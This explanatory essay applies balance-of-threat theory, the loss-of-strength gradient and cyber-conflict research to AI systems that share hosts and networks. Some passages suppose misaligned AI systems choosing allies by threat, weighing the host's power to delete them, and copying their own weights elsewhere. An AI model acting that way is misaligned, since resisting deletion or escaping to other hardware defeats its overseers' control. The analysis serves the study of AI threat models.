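# Proximity and the loss-of-strength gradient for AI systems that share compute and networks

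## What does proximity mean in balance-of-threat theory, and why ask about it for AI?

Balance-of-threat theory holds that states ally against whichever power threatens them most, which need not be the strongest one. The American political scientist Stephen Walt set it out in a 1985 article and then at length in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). How threatening a power looks depends partly on how close it is, which Walt calls proximity. This idea is straightforward for France and Germany but harder to apply to AI systems, which have no territory and can run as many copies in many places. It is relevant to AI safety because some researchers worry about misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Several such systems might side with one another, with people, or with nobody. If threat drives that choice, it matters who or what is near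 them.

### From power to threat

Walt's theory is a correction to balance-of-power theory. Kenneth Waltz's version of that older theory starts from the fact that no government stands above states to protect them from each other. Each state has to provide its own security, and a state much stronger than the rest is a danger to them whatever it currently plans. Waltz (1988) observed in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that too much weakness may invite an attack, but too much strength may lead other states to arm and join forces against the dominant one. He had written in 1979 that smaller states "flock to the weaker side" if they are free to choose.

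Balancing means allying with others against the source of a threat. Its opposite, bandwagoning, means siding with that source, usually in the hope that it will leave the new ally alone or share its gains. A great deal of foreign policy depends on which is more common. According to Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, if states balance, conquest does not benefit the conqueror, and a great power that meddles far from home tends to unite the locals against it. If they bandwagon, one success leads to another. Walt's book argues that American officials mostly expected states to bandwagon throughout the Cold War, and so fought in Vietnam partly to keep allies elsewhere from defecting.

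Walt had studied with Waltz at Berkeley and thought his balance-of-power theory right as a first approximation, but the great alliances of the twentieth century did not fit it. *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt, 1988) gives figures for three cases. At the start of the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of world industrial production, and Germany and Austria had 19.2 percent. After the United States joined and Russia dropped out, the share held by the opponents of Germany and Austria was 51.7 percent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Russia outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In 1950, the United States produced about 40 percent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, but the rich industrial countries sided with Washington. If states balanced against power alone, they should have joined the weaker side.

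Walt's answer was that power is only one ingredient of threat. He names four.

Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as population, industry, technology and armed forces. *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism*, a 2024 interview in the Fletcher Security Review, uses the United States as an example. It argues that for most of the time since 1900, the United States has tried to stop any other great power from dominating Europe or Asia, because a country that dominated either region might have a larger economy than the United States and could send forces anywhere.

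In balance-of-threat theory, proximity means geographic nearness, and the standard example is the Cold War. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States but was next to the countries of Eurasia, while the United States was an ocean away.

Offensive power means the specific capabilities that endanger another state's territory or political stability, such as long-range mobile forces or an ideology that might spread. Before 1914, Germany built a battle fleet partly to make Britain more cautious. Britain saw the fleet as a threat, built more ships and drew closer to France and Russia.

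The fourth ingredient is how aggressive a state's intentions appear to others. Finland and Sweden gave up long traditions of neutrality to join NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Walt says in the same interview that Russia was no stronger than the Soviet Union had been, but it looked more dangerous and more willing to take risks.

Walt (2002), in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, concedes that nobody has found a valid way to combine the components of threat, and that even one of them can be hard to measure. He also thinks that a state is more likely to stay neutral or hedge when it cannot tell which of several threats is the worst. Before the Second World War, for example, the countries of Central and Eastern Europe did not balance vigorously against Nazi Germany, in part because they also feared the Soviet Union and each other. The lack of a way to combine the components will matter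 for AI, since an actor that scores high on proximity and low on everything else has no definite rank.

### What Walt says about nearness

Walt's wording on proximity has barely changed since the 1980s. Because the ability to project power declines with distance, he writes in the 2002 chapter, "states that are nearby pose a greater threat than those that are far away." The 1987 book cites the economist Kenneth Boulding, who called this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. The claim holds other things equal, so a distant power with frightening weapons can pose a greater threat than a weak neighbour. It also covers only how much threat a state poses, not how the threatened party will respond.

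Walt uses distance to explain why so few countries balanced against the United States after the Soviet collapse, when American power had no rival. Moving an army across an ocean and onto a hostile shore is extremely difficult. The major powers of Europe and Asia live beside one another, so they worry more about each other than about the United States, and many of them want it as an ally because it is strong and far away. But he also thinks American ground troops in Europe or Asia alarm other states less than the American ability to hit targets almost anywhere. If so, long-range weapons can make up for much of the power lost over distance.

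Walt also notes that America's isolation makes territorial disputes with other major powers less likely. In the theory, then, nearness both makes a given amount of strength easier to use and gives the parties more to quarrel over. Between states, these two effects nearly always occur together because a shared border produces both. They may not occur together for AI systems.

A state may balance against a threatening neighbour or give in to it. If states balance, Walt expects a checkerboard of alliances, in which each state is at odds with the one next door and friendly with the one beyond. The *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft ascribed to Kautilya, likewise classes the king on a conqueror's border as an enemy and the king on that enemy's far side as a friend. If states give in, the result is a sphere of influence. Small states beside a great power may be so exposed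 that they bandwagon, or align with the threatening power, especially when it has already shown that it can compel obedience. Walt's example is Finland, which accommodated the Soviet Union after losing two wars to it within five years. He argues that weak states are generally more likely to bandwagon because they can do little to change the outcome and so must try to end up on the winning side.

*Do states align with or against the power they fear the most?* (The American Interest, 2017) retells a debate from Thucydides that contains both arguments. In the winter of 415 BC, the small Sicilian city of Camarina had to choose between Syracuse, which was large and close, and Athens, a naval power from across the sea. The Syracusan speaker argued that Camarina should join Syracuse out of fear, because Athens was far away and a victorious Syracuse would remember who had opposed it. The Athenian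 envoy agreed that Syracuse was to be feared, but argued that this made the distant sea power a safer friend than the large city next door. According to Thucydides, the Camarinaeans told both sides that they would help neither, but privately meant to give Syracuse a little aid.

Finland is a longer-running example of the same point. Its border with Russia has hardly moved since the 1940s, yet in that time it went from accommodating Russia to joining an alliance hostile to it. *From Soft Power to Hard Power* (Feldman, 2023) uses Walt's theory to trace the last thirty years of that change. Because proximity stayed constant, it cannot explain the change, but it helps explain why Russia was the country Finnish governments had to have a policy on.

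Walt tested the theory on two regions. In his 1987 book on the Middle East from 1955 to 1979, his main finding was that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Shared ideology was a weaker motive than threat, and neither foreign aid nor political penetration did much by itself to create allies. Proximity affected whom governments balanced against, since they chose their alliances mostly in response to other states in the region and paid much less attention to the balance between the superpowers. In his 1988 article on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, Walt concludes that threat predicts their alliances better than power alone or the bandwagoning hypothesis.

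Iran in 1946 is the most telling episode for proximity, because Iran was weak, its neighbour was a superpower, and its possible protector, the United States, was distant and reluctant. Soviet troops were still in the north after the British and Americans had left. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation by negotiating an oil agreement and bringing three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. By late September he had decided this was failing, and on 17 October, on the Shah's orders, he removed the Tudeh ministers. The United States had so far offered little beyond advice to rely on the United Nations, and it announced a sale of military equipment only eleven days later. Walt reads this as a weak state balancing against its neighbour without any firm promise of help. He also reports that several historians give much of the credit to the American ambassador,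 who had been urging resistance in private, which makes the case less clear evidence for that reading.

Other scholars dispute how general the pattern is. The historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing was the usual choice, and Schweller argued that states often join the stronger side for gain, without being threatened. In *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World*, from the same 2002 volume as Walt's chapter, Wohlforth accepts that the most pressing threats tend to be local but sees this as a reason not to expect balancing, because states busy with their neighbours neglect the larger danger. For example, Russia was still collaborating with Napoleon in 1811, partly because it had aims against the Ottoman Empire that Britain opposed.

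### How an AI system runs

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. The company that trains the model, its developer, decides how to change it and who may use it. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter a copy.

To run a copy of a model, engineers load its weights into the memory of specialised chips. A large model seldom fits on one chip, so they split it across several, often in one server but sometimes in more, and these chips exchange data constantly as the model produces its output. A cluster is a large group of servers on a fast internal network, and one data centre may house several clusters. Developers usually run many copies of a popular model at once, and each copy handles many conversations in parallel. The copies have the same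 weights but separate working memory, so information from a conversation with one copy reaches the others only if software passes it on.

Many models now work as agents, meaning a surrounding program carries out the model's instructions on a computer and returns the results. Engineers commonly confine this activity to a sandbox, a restricted environment with access to only certain files and network connections. The sandbox may run on a different machine from the chips that hold the model's weights, possibly in a different building. Sandbox walls, logins and networks with no outside connection are all access boundaries, points that a system may not pass without permission.

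The host is the company that owns and runs the computers. Google both develops and hosts its Gemini models. Anthropic develops Claude but has long run it on machines belonging to Amazon and Google, among others. A large host has thousands of customers, or tenants, whose programs run side by side but which the host's software keeps separate. Two AI systems can therefore be co-located in different senses. They may share only a site, or they may share a cluster, a network service such as a file store, or even a chip.

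### The question for AI

Suppose that several misaligned AI systems, built by different developers and with different goals, chose allies the way Walt's states do, by asking who threatened them most. Whose proximity would matter most? The host can switch off the machines and delete whatever is on them. A rival system on the same infrastructure may want the same chips, and might be able to read or change the same files. Humanity has far more aggregate power than any one company or system, but very few people have access to the machines.

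Walt wrote about states, and almost no published work has applied his idea of proximity to AI. Applying it to AI extends his theory beyond the evidence he gathered for it. The extension is substantial, because AI systems lack three features of states. A state has a fixed territory, which gives it a definite distance from every other state. It has borders, which an enemy must cross and over which neighbours quarrel. There is also only one of each state, so an army that occupies Finland has occupied all of it. Deleting one copy of an AI system's weights leaves the others intact, and two copies may have different hosts and different neighbours. AI systems also do not operate in anything like the anarchy from which Waltz began, since they run on somebody's property and under some country's law.

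Unlike Finland, which cannot move away from Russia, an AI system can be moved to other hardware. Sending a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes a little over two hours, provided that somebody, or the system itself, has the access to send them.

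## How does strength fall with distance between states?

Walt's claim about nearness rests on the loss-of-strength gradient, which Boulding set out in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). Strength falls with distance for mostly practical reasons. In *The furthest the weakest how logistics creates national power*, Beaumont (2018) explains that an army far from its bases depends on longer and more complex supply lines, so it can put less strength into the field. The American think tank Defense Priorities (2024) adds that distance reduces how much force an attacker can concentrate and coordinate at the decisive point.

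### Boulding's model

Boulding simplified the world to two countries on a line. Put A at one end and B at the other, a distance $D$ apart, and let $x$ be the distance from A. A has home strength $H_A$, the strength it can use at its own base, and loses $s_A$, its gradient, for each unit of distance. At $x$ its strength is therefore

$$S_A(x) = H_A - s_A x.$$

A point at distance $x$ from A is $D - x$ from B, so B's strength there is

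$$S_B(x) = H_B - s_B(D - x).$$

Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in $x$ gives the point where neither side is stronger:

$$x^* = \frac{H_A - H_B + s_B D}{s_A + s_B}.$$

According to *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* (Adamson and Kimbrough, 2018), Boulding treated this point in his model as the border between A's territory and B's.

A can overpower B at B's home only if the strength A has left after the journey exceeds B's home strength, which means $H_A - s_A D > H_B$, or equivalently $D < (H_A - H_B)/s_A$. B's own gradient does not appear because B is fighting at its base and loses nothing to distance, so in this model a weaker country is safe only if its enemy loses enough strength on the way.

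Suppose A has a home strength of 100, B has 60, and they are 10 units apart. If both lose 5 points per unit, the point of equal strength is 9 units from A, where each side has 55. A is stronger along nine-tenths of the line but reaches B's base with only 50 against B's 60, so B is safe. Suppose better transport then halves the loss for both sides, to 2.5 points per unit. A reaches B's base with 75 and can overpower B. The point of equal strength would be 13 units from A, beyond B's base, so A is stronger everywhere between them.

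The change in transport was the same for both countries, but it made only the weaker one unsafe. With these strengths, that happens when the loss falls below 4 points per unit of distance. If the loss fell to zero, home strength alone would decide who could overpower whom, and this part of Walt's proximity component would disappear, although neighbours might still have more to quarrel about.

### Forward bases

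A forward base is a position near the target from which a state can use its strength with less loss. Under the steep gradient, A's force of 100 loses 5 points per unit of distance. Suppose this loss is spread evenly, so that every part of the force loses 5 percent of its original size per unit. If A stations 40 of its 100 points at a base 8 units out, 2 units from B, those 40 points lose a tenth of their strength on the way to B and arrive as 36. The 60 points at home lose half and arrive as 30. A can now bring 66 points against B's 60 without adding to its total strength. Without the base, A would need a home strength of 132 to bring 66 points.

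The base weakens A's defense at home, even if supplying it takes no resources. The 40 points at the base would shrink to 24 if A had to call them home, so A can defend itself with 84 points instead of 100.

Boulding had the Cold War in mind. According to *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016), he thought stationing forces in Europe was a more reasonable way for the United States to improve its relative strength than building up its total power, although he hedged this conclusion heavily. Demarest and colleagues also read his diagram as showing that B could push the point of equal strength towards A even if A had added more strength. This cannot happen with straight lines and fixed gradients, because $x^*$ then depends on the difference between the two home strengths. B would also need a flatter gradient to push the point towards A.

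Beaumont, an Australian army officer, writes that a state can either keep troops near the places where it expects to fight, which makes them easier to supply, or keep them at home and pay for the ships, aircraft and stores to send them out when needed.

### Miles, costs and third parties

The model can use measures of distance other than miles. Demarest and colleagues distinguish straight-line distance from cost distance, which is the time, money and other resources needed to move people and things. They also define risk distance as how far a force can go before going further becomes imprudent. A rise in cost distance can shorten risk distance. In very hot, dry weather, for example, a commander may have to stop closer to home.

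In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book, the economist Thomas Schelling (1963) observed that if distance is measured in transport costs, the model doesn't need a separate gradient. This fits the condition for overpowering B, where the gradient and distance appear only as the product $s_A D$. Doubling the distance while halving the loss per unit leaves B exactly as safe. Distance in this sense also need not be symmetrical. If A has better transport than B, then A is nearer to B than B is to A. For actors without territory, this broader definition of distance is the most useful feature of the model, because anything that reduces the strength one actor can use against another could count as distance.

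Schelling objected that Boulding's model leaves out third parties and uncertainty. It has only two countries, so it cannot include a third that might deter the stronger one, and Schelling doubted that it could explain how the Americans won their independence from Britain. Boulding's attacker advances until the two sides are equally strong and stops there, but an offensive that loses momentum in enemy territory may end in a retreat. The model also cannot represent a gamble such as Germany's attempt to defeat France quickly in 1914. These are serious gaps for a theory of alliances, where third parties and guesses about the future matter a great deal. The model is better suited to the narrower question of how much strength one side can use at a given place.

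### Did missiles and aircraft flatten the gradient?

Boulding came to think that forward bases were losing their importance. According to Beaumont, this was because moving troops and equipment had become faster and less dangerous, and because there had been "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile." In the model, faster and safer movement means that strength falls less per unit of distance. Longer range means that some weapons do not have to be carried to the target's border.

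He did argue that range hurts the attacker in one way, because the further a projectile flies, the harder it is to know whether it hit its target and so to aim the next one. Schelling doubted that distance was the problem. He pointed out that during the Battle of the Marne in 1914, German headquarters almost entirely lost touch with its own units, and a lieutenant colonel sent to the front to find out what was happening gave the order to retreat.

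For a while after the Cold War, events seemed to favour Boulding's later view. The United States and its partners closed many overseas bases, and forces sent from home won striking victories from the 1991 Gulf War onwards. Beaumont takes Boulding's remark about projectiles from a 2007 article in *Comparative Strategy* by K. Webb, who thought Boulding's later view was mistaken. Webb argued that distance still matters because war is competitive and no country remains a great power for ever. In Boulding's terms, the first reason means that B can spend money to make A's gradient steeper.

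Beaumont describes how anti-access weapons, such as missiles that can hit approaching ships and aircraft, raised the cost of transport again for Western forces. These weapons also had long ranges, but their owners used them to keep distant enemies away. Long range can therefore flatten one side's gradient and steepen the other's, and which effect is larger depends on who is attacking.

States also still have to transport heavy equipment. In the Gulf War, ships carried about 85 percent of the dry cargo sent to the region, and aircraft carried the rest.

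### Testing the gradient

To test Boulding's idea, researchers first have to decide where to measure distance from. Cooley (2018), in *Calculating Historical Intercapital Distances*, notes that studies of conflict frequently use the distance between capitals as a stand-in for lost strength. According to Entropic Thoughts' *War*, a blog essay that summarises Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's early-1980s book *The War Trap*, he measured from a country's centre of power, usually the landmass containing its capital, to the closest point of the other country. If he had measured from every possession, almost every country in the early 1900s would have counted as Britain's neighbour. His measure doesn't treat an empire with territory everywhere as near everyone, because the strength it can send still comes mostly from one place. Deciding where to measure from will also be difficult for an AI system with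 copies in many places.

Bueno de Mesquita combined this distance with each country's share of world population, metal production, fuel consumption and military spending, which together gave its strength at home. He used the similarity of two countries' alliances to estimate how much they disagreed, and so what each could gain or lose by a war. The expected value of a war to country $i$ is then

$$E(U_i) = P_i U_W + (1 - P_i) U_L,$$

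where $P_i$ is its chance of winning, $U_W$ is the value of winning and $U_L$ the value of losing. Distance enters through $P_i$, because a country that loses strength on the way is less likely to win.

Boulding's example illustrates this if we assume, for simplicity, that A's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength at B's base. Let winning be worth 1 and losing −1. With the steep gradient, A's chance is 50/110, or about 45 percent, and the expected value of war is −0.09. With the flat gradient, A's chance is 75/135, or about 56 percent, and the expected value is +0.11. The quarrel and the home strengths are the same in both cases, but A has a reason to attack only with the flat gradient.

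Bueno de Mesquita reported that 76 percent of the countries that started wars had a positive expected value by his measure, compared with 14 percent of those that did not start them. This is good evidence for the whole calculation, but distance is only one of its three inputs, so the figures do not show how much of its success is due to the gradient.

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, neighbours fight each other more often because they can reach each other. Entropic Thoughts contrasts this with explanations that treat neighbours as unusually hostile because of culture or old territorial claims. Defense Priorities gives more weight to the quarrels themselves, such as those over Kashmir and the South China Sea. It argues that closeness makes them harder to settle, because each side knows it is vulnerable, arms itself, and may be tempted to strike first. Both explanations could be right, and data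 on states can hardly distinguish between them.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, applies the gradient to another long dispute, over whether countries are more likely to clash when they are evenly matched or when one is much stronger. According to its subtitle, neglect of the gradient has obscured how relative power matters. Boulding's example shows how this could happen. A has a strength of 100 at home and B has 60, but if A loses 4 points per unit of distance, they are equal at B's base. A researcher who compared only home strengths would classify a clash there as one between unequal countries.

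Civil wars offer a different test, because the government and the rebels are in the same country. Buhaug and Gates (2002), in *The Geography of Civil War*, mapped the battle zones of every civil war from 1946 to 2000, found the centre of each, and analysed what determined its size and its position relative to the capital. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, applied Boulding's model to civil wars. Fighting should occur where the two sides are about equally strong, since a side that is clearly outmatched ought to give in without a battle. A stronger government pushes the point of equal strength outwards, so its civil wars should begin further from the capital. Buhaug used new data on where each conflict started, along with several measures of state and rebel strength. Even a clear pattern would leave some doubt about the cause, because powerful states are often large, which leaves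 more room for wars far from the capital.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by fixing the costs in advance. Adamson and Kimbrough placed two players at opposite ends of a line of five battlefields, each worth 2,000 units of experimental money. A player paid a fixed fee to enter a battlefield (10 units in one treatment and 350 in the other) and then chose how much effort to spend there. The players split each battlefield's value in proportion to their effort. A unit of effort cost 3 at a player's own base and 3 more for each step away from it, so it cost 15 at the opponent's base.

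The size of the fee determines whether the visitor should always enter. If both players choose their best effort at one player's base, the visitor wins a sixth of the prize, worth 333, and spends 278 on effort, which leaves about 56 before the fee. Entering is still worthwhile with a fee of 10, so in theory both players should fight everywhere, and distance alone creates no exclusive territory. With a fee of 350, the visitor would lose money. It should still enter sometimes, because an owner who never expected a visitor would stop defending. The theory predicts that the visitor enters 28 percent of the time.

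*The supply side determinants of territory* (Adamson and Kimbrough, 2023) reports an experiment with 144 participants. Half knew all the rules and met a new opponent each round. In this group, the estimated rate of entry at the opponent's base was about 77 percent with the low fee and 43 percent with the high one. One step closer to home, the rates were 93 and 64 percent, while the model predicted 100 and 70. The exact predictions failed, and players tended to spend too much effort, but entry fell with distance, and it fell much faster with the high fee. The pattern was very similar in the other half, who played the same opponent repeatedly and did not know how effort translated into winnings. Adamson and Kimbrough suggest that their model helps explain why new transport technologies have historically redrawn borders.

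The useful result for AI systems is that a gradual loss of strength makes a distant player weaker, while a fixed entry fee can keep it out altogether. A login or a sandbox looks more like the entry fee than the gradual loss, although this comparison extends the experiment, which was not about computers.

### Powers across the water

The sea is the closest thing between states to a fixed loss of strength on entry, one that doesn't grow with distance. John Mearsheimer, a realist like Walt, calls the difficulty of invading across an ocean the stopping power of water. The difficulty lies mainly in landing on a defended shore, since ships move heavy cargo cheaply. An ally on the far side removes that obstacle, as in 1991, when the American army that fought Iraq could unload in Saudi ports.

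Much of Georealism, the theory in Frendem's *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (2016), rests on the claim that great powers separated by water, or by another great power, usually cannot use force against each other without allies. An offshore state such as Britain therefore faces no direct threat from neighbours. A continental state could threaten it only by building a large navy, which it can seldom afford while it has rivals on land. The danger is that several continental powers will form a strong alliance, no longer need to guard against each other, and spend the savings on ships. Frendem expects the offshore state to prevent this by promising support to some powers and threatening others, a strategy he calls "divide and deter", and to take a more active part only if that fails.

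The historical record fits the idea that offshore powers provoke less opposition. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that posed comparable threats of dominance across the oceans. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over five centuries, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

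Levy and Thompson explain this by motives rather than distance. They argue that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. If so, an offshore power looks less threatening partly because of its intentions, which Walt lists as a different factor from proximity. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a state that cannot easily hold land overseas has less reason to want it. But they would lead to different predictions about a distant power that did want to conquer its rivals and had the means to reach them.

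Frendem's theory also covers a case that Boulding's two-country line cannot represent, in which a state's neighbour and the strongest power are different countries. A power that dominates the whole system threatens every state, but a neighbour can do just as much damage to the states next to it. Austria, Prussia and Russia erased Poland from the map between 1772 and 1795, though none of them dominated Europe. Opposing the would-be dominant power uses up resources that a state may need against its neighbours, and gives those neighbours a chance to ally with that power. Frendem predicts that a state will balance against the strong power if this does not expose it too much to its neighbours and if siding with the strong power would help that power take over. It will bandwagon with the strong power if balancing would leave it too exposed to its neighbours and bandwagoning would not help that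 power take over. If both choices are dangerous, it will mix them. He reports that statistical tests and case studies of European politics from 1683 to 1913 support the theory.

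## Does distance matter in cyberspace?

Boulding's gradient reflects the difficulty of moving soldiers and equipment over distance. A network attack moves only data, and a signal crosses 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about a twentieth of a second. If states could do all their fighting this way, the gradient would be almost flat. Scholars of cyber conflict disagree about how much it has flattened. They study people attacking other people's computers, but their work is the closest available evidence on what proximity means between parties that reach each other through networks.

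People who debate whether distance matters in cyberspace often mix three claims: that distance does not slow or weaken an attack, that it does not predict who attacks whom, and that it does not change how threatened people feel. Any of these could be true without the others. A government able to attack every country with equal ease might attack only its neighbors, because its quarrels are with them. People might also fear a nearby enemy more than a distant one that could do the same damage.

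### The case that networks abolish distance

*Deciphering Cyberpower* (Sheldon, 2011) gave five reasons why attackers had the advantage over defenders. Networks run on vulnerable protocols, and their defenders concentrate on detecting threats instead of fixing weaknesses. Attacks seem instantaneous to a human observer, and an attacker has to succeed only once. Range is "not an issue", because an attack can come from anywhere in the world. It is usually hard to prove who was responsible. Finally, modern societies depend so heavily on computers that attackers have plenty of targets.

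Only the point about range directly concerns distance, but speed matters too. An army has to mobilise and travel, which gives the other side some warning, whereas a network attack may give none. Sheldon also thought entry was cheap, since a small group with ordinary computers could buy or download much of what it needed. If he was right, online attackers face neither the high entry fee nor the rising cost of distance in Adamson and Kimbrough's battlefield experiment.

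Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how little distance can matter. In 2003, according to *Bandwidth Cascades* (2013), an article in the Small Wars Journal, the Sapphire worm infected about 74,000 systems around the world in 30 minutes, 90 percent of them in the first ten. It did nothing except copy itself, but the traffic it created disrupted cash machines and airline scheduling.

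In their 2022 book on cyber persistence theory, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states with connected networks are in constant contact. Two countries can leave each other alone for years behind a land border, but each can always reach the other online, and software always has weaknesses that have not yet been found or fixed. In their view, a state that waits to be attacked before it acts will therefore keep losing ground. The review *How cyberspace affects international relations* lists the theory among those that expect states to engage persistently and exploit each other's vulnerabilities.

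Taken literally, constant contact would make every connected state a neighbour of every other. Proximity would then be the same for every pair, so it could not help a state judge which of the others was most threatening. Proximity would therefore no longer be a factor in Walt's theory, at least for threats that travel by network.

### The case that geography returns

Three years after his list, Sheldon argued in *Geopolitics and Cyber Power* (2014) that geography still mattered a great deal. An attack starts with a person at a machine in some country, passes through cables or satellites that somebody owns, and ends at another machine on some state's territory. Companies choose where to bring undersea cables ashore partly based on the length of the crossing and the risk that a ship will tear them.

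Sheldon's main point is about motives. His example is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, and he considers who could have made it. Britain, France and Germany had the skill and money but perhaps not the political will. Russia had the skill but also valuable ties with Iran. The Gulf Arab states had the money but not the skill, and were close enough to Iran to fear retaliation. The United States and Israel had both the means and the motive, though neither has officially acknowledged a role. In this account, nearness made an attack less likely because a neighbour can hit back in other ways.

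In *The Revenge of Geography in Cyberspace* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019), Katherine Mansted writes that states have power over the equipment and companies inside their borders. The US National Security Agency believed it had a home-field advantage because most internet traffic passed through the United States. China built its system for blocking foreign websites into equipment in China. Russia, India, Indonesia and Vietnam have passed laws requiring companies to keep certain data within their borders. Mansted also writes that online hostility largely follows older political divisions. For example, the governments of Japan, the Philippines and Vietnam expect cyberattacks from China when tensions rise over disputed territory.

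The two sides are partly describing different things. Sheldon's 2011 article divides cyberspace into layers, from the hardware at the bottom to the information people read at the top, and argues that control of one layer does not bring control of the others. Location matters much more to the owner of the hardware than to the sender of a message. A government that owns a cable can cut it, but somebody can trick an enemy commander with a false message without owning any cables.

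### What can an attacker win over a network?

An attack can reach its target easily and still achieve very little. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that most warnings about cyberwar describe what attackers could do but not what they would gain. The ability to hurt people is everywhere, so it is a poor guide to who will be hurt. Pedestrians walk in front of stopped cars every day, although any driver could kill them by pressing the accelerator.

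According to Gartzke, states use force mainly to conquer, by taking and holding people or resources, or to coerce, by hurting or threatening an enemy until it does what they want. Network attacks are poor tools for conquest because the damage is usually temporary. An attacker can shut down a power grid or a headquarters, but unless it has forces ready to exploit the confusion, the victim repairs the damage and the balance of power changes little. Gartzke compares this to Pearl Harbor, which American officials often invoke when they warn about cyberattacks. The Japanese raid in 1941 put much of the US Pacific Fleet out of action, and Japan used the time to seize territory across South-East Asia. Without those invasions, the raid would have gained Japan very little.

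Network attacks are hard to use for coercion. A threat works only if the target believes it, and the most convincing way to threaten a network attack is to reveal the weakness it would use. The target can then often fix that weakness, whereas it cannot disable a bomber just by learning that it exists. Anonymity also makes coercion harder, because a victim cannot give in to an attacker it cannot identify. Even if the victim does give in, the attacker has no good way to prove that it could attack again.

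Gartzke concludes that network attacks mainly help states that already have strong conventional forces. If so, distance matters again, because those forces still have to travel. Sheldon's 2011 article supports part of this argument. The 2007 attacks on Estonia did not sway its government, even though it was one of the world's most computer-dependent countries, and Stuxnet did not persuade Iran to give up its nuclear programme.

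A statistical comparison of the timing of cyberattacks and physical violence in the wars in Ukraine and Syria suggests that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting (Kostyuk and Zhukov 2017, *Invisible Digital Front*). *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (Kostyuk and Gartzke 2022) reports a broader analysis of rival states from 2000 to 2010, which found that states mostly used cyber operations separately from military ones, rather than together with them or instead of them. One reason Kostyuk and Gartzke give is that finding a way into a particular network takes time, which makes it hard to coordinate with events on the battlefield. Another is that cyber operations are best for stealing secrets and swaying opinion, while taking a neighbour's land requires troops.

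The later analysis partly revises Gartzke's 2013 argument. He expected network attacks to serve mostly as an aid to conventional force, but the analysis found that they rarely did. Much of what states do online does not depend on armies, so the difficulty of moving armies does not limit it. The published version of the study, Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, found that countries take part in more cyber conflict and less conventional conflict as their internet access grows. Kostyuk and Gartzke attribute this to information becoming more valuable relative to territory. Supporters of cyber persistence theory could accept nearly all of this, since they expect states to gain by steady theft and interference, without conquering or coercing anyone.

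How much distance matters therefore depends on what the attacker wants, because distance still protects land but gives secrets much less protection. Gartzke was writing about states, and his argument may apply poorly to AI systems. An AI system's weights and working memory are data, so an attacker with enough access could copy, alter or delete them remotely. That would be much closer to conquest than anything a network attack can do to a country, although other copies of the system might survive.

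### Does distance slow an attack?

The evidence mostly suggests that physical distance does not matter in cyberspace. During Georgia's war with Russia in August 2008, for example, attackers flooded Georgian websites with more requests than the sites could handle (a distributed denial-of-service attack). According to *Bandwidth Cascades*, the traffic came from computers in the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Latvia, and researchers thought the server that directed the attack was in the United States. The Georgian president and defence ministry moved their websites overseas to an American company, Tulip Systems, but its servers soon came under attack too.

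But Georgia was vulnerable partly because of its location. Nearly half of its thirteen internet connections ran through Russia, where the attackers rerouted and blocked Georgian traffic. A country with the same number of computers but better connections to other neighbours would have been harder to cut off. Georgia's vulnerability came from its place in the network, which depended on geography because cables tend to run between neighbouring countries.

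Stuxnet's main obstacle was also a gap in the network rather than distance. Industrial control systems like those at Natanz generally have no permanent internet connection, so the worm's makers designed it to spread on removable drives, and somebody probably carried it into the plant. *Bandwidth Cascades* estimates that it destroyed perhaps 1,000 of Iran's 8,528 centrifuges. It also escaped from Natanz and infected about 100,000 systems worldwide, with 60 percent in Iran, 18 percent in Indonesia and 8 percent in India. Nobody intended it to reach Indonesia. In terms of the battlefield experiment, distance added almost no difficulty once the attackers had got the worm into the plant.

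Preparation takes much longer than the attack. The article estimates that Stuxnet may have taken six months and five to ten core developers, who also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Such knowledge may be easier to get about a neighbour, whose language and companies are more familiar, but nobody seems to have measured how much easier.

Armies can also control networks by holding the territory where the cables are, an option that a distant hacker does not have. *Strategic Interdependence* (Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) used data on the location of internet outages in the Russia–Ukraine war in 2022 and 2023, and found that the two sides were more likely to disrupt access during mobile offensives. When the front was static, they had more reason to keep it working, because they could use it for coordination, intelligence and deception.

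### Does distance predict who attacks whom?

Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, tested whether attacks cluster in space. They used reports of intrusion attempts collected by the Internet Storm Center, a volunteer warning service, from 2003 to 2007. Their sample was the 62 countries with more than 500,000 internet users. For each week, they calculated Moran's $I$, a standard measure of whether nearby places have similar values:

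$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

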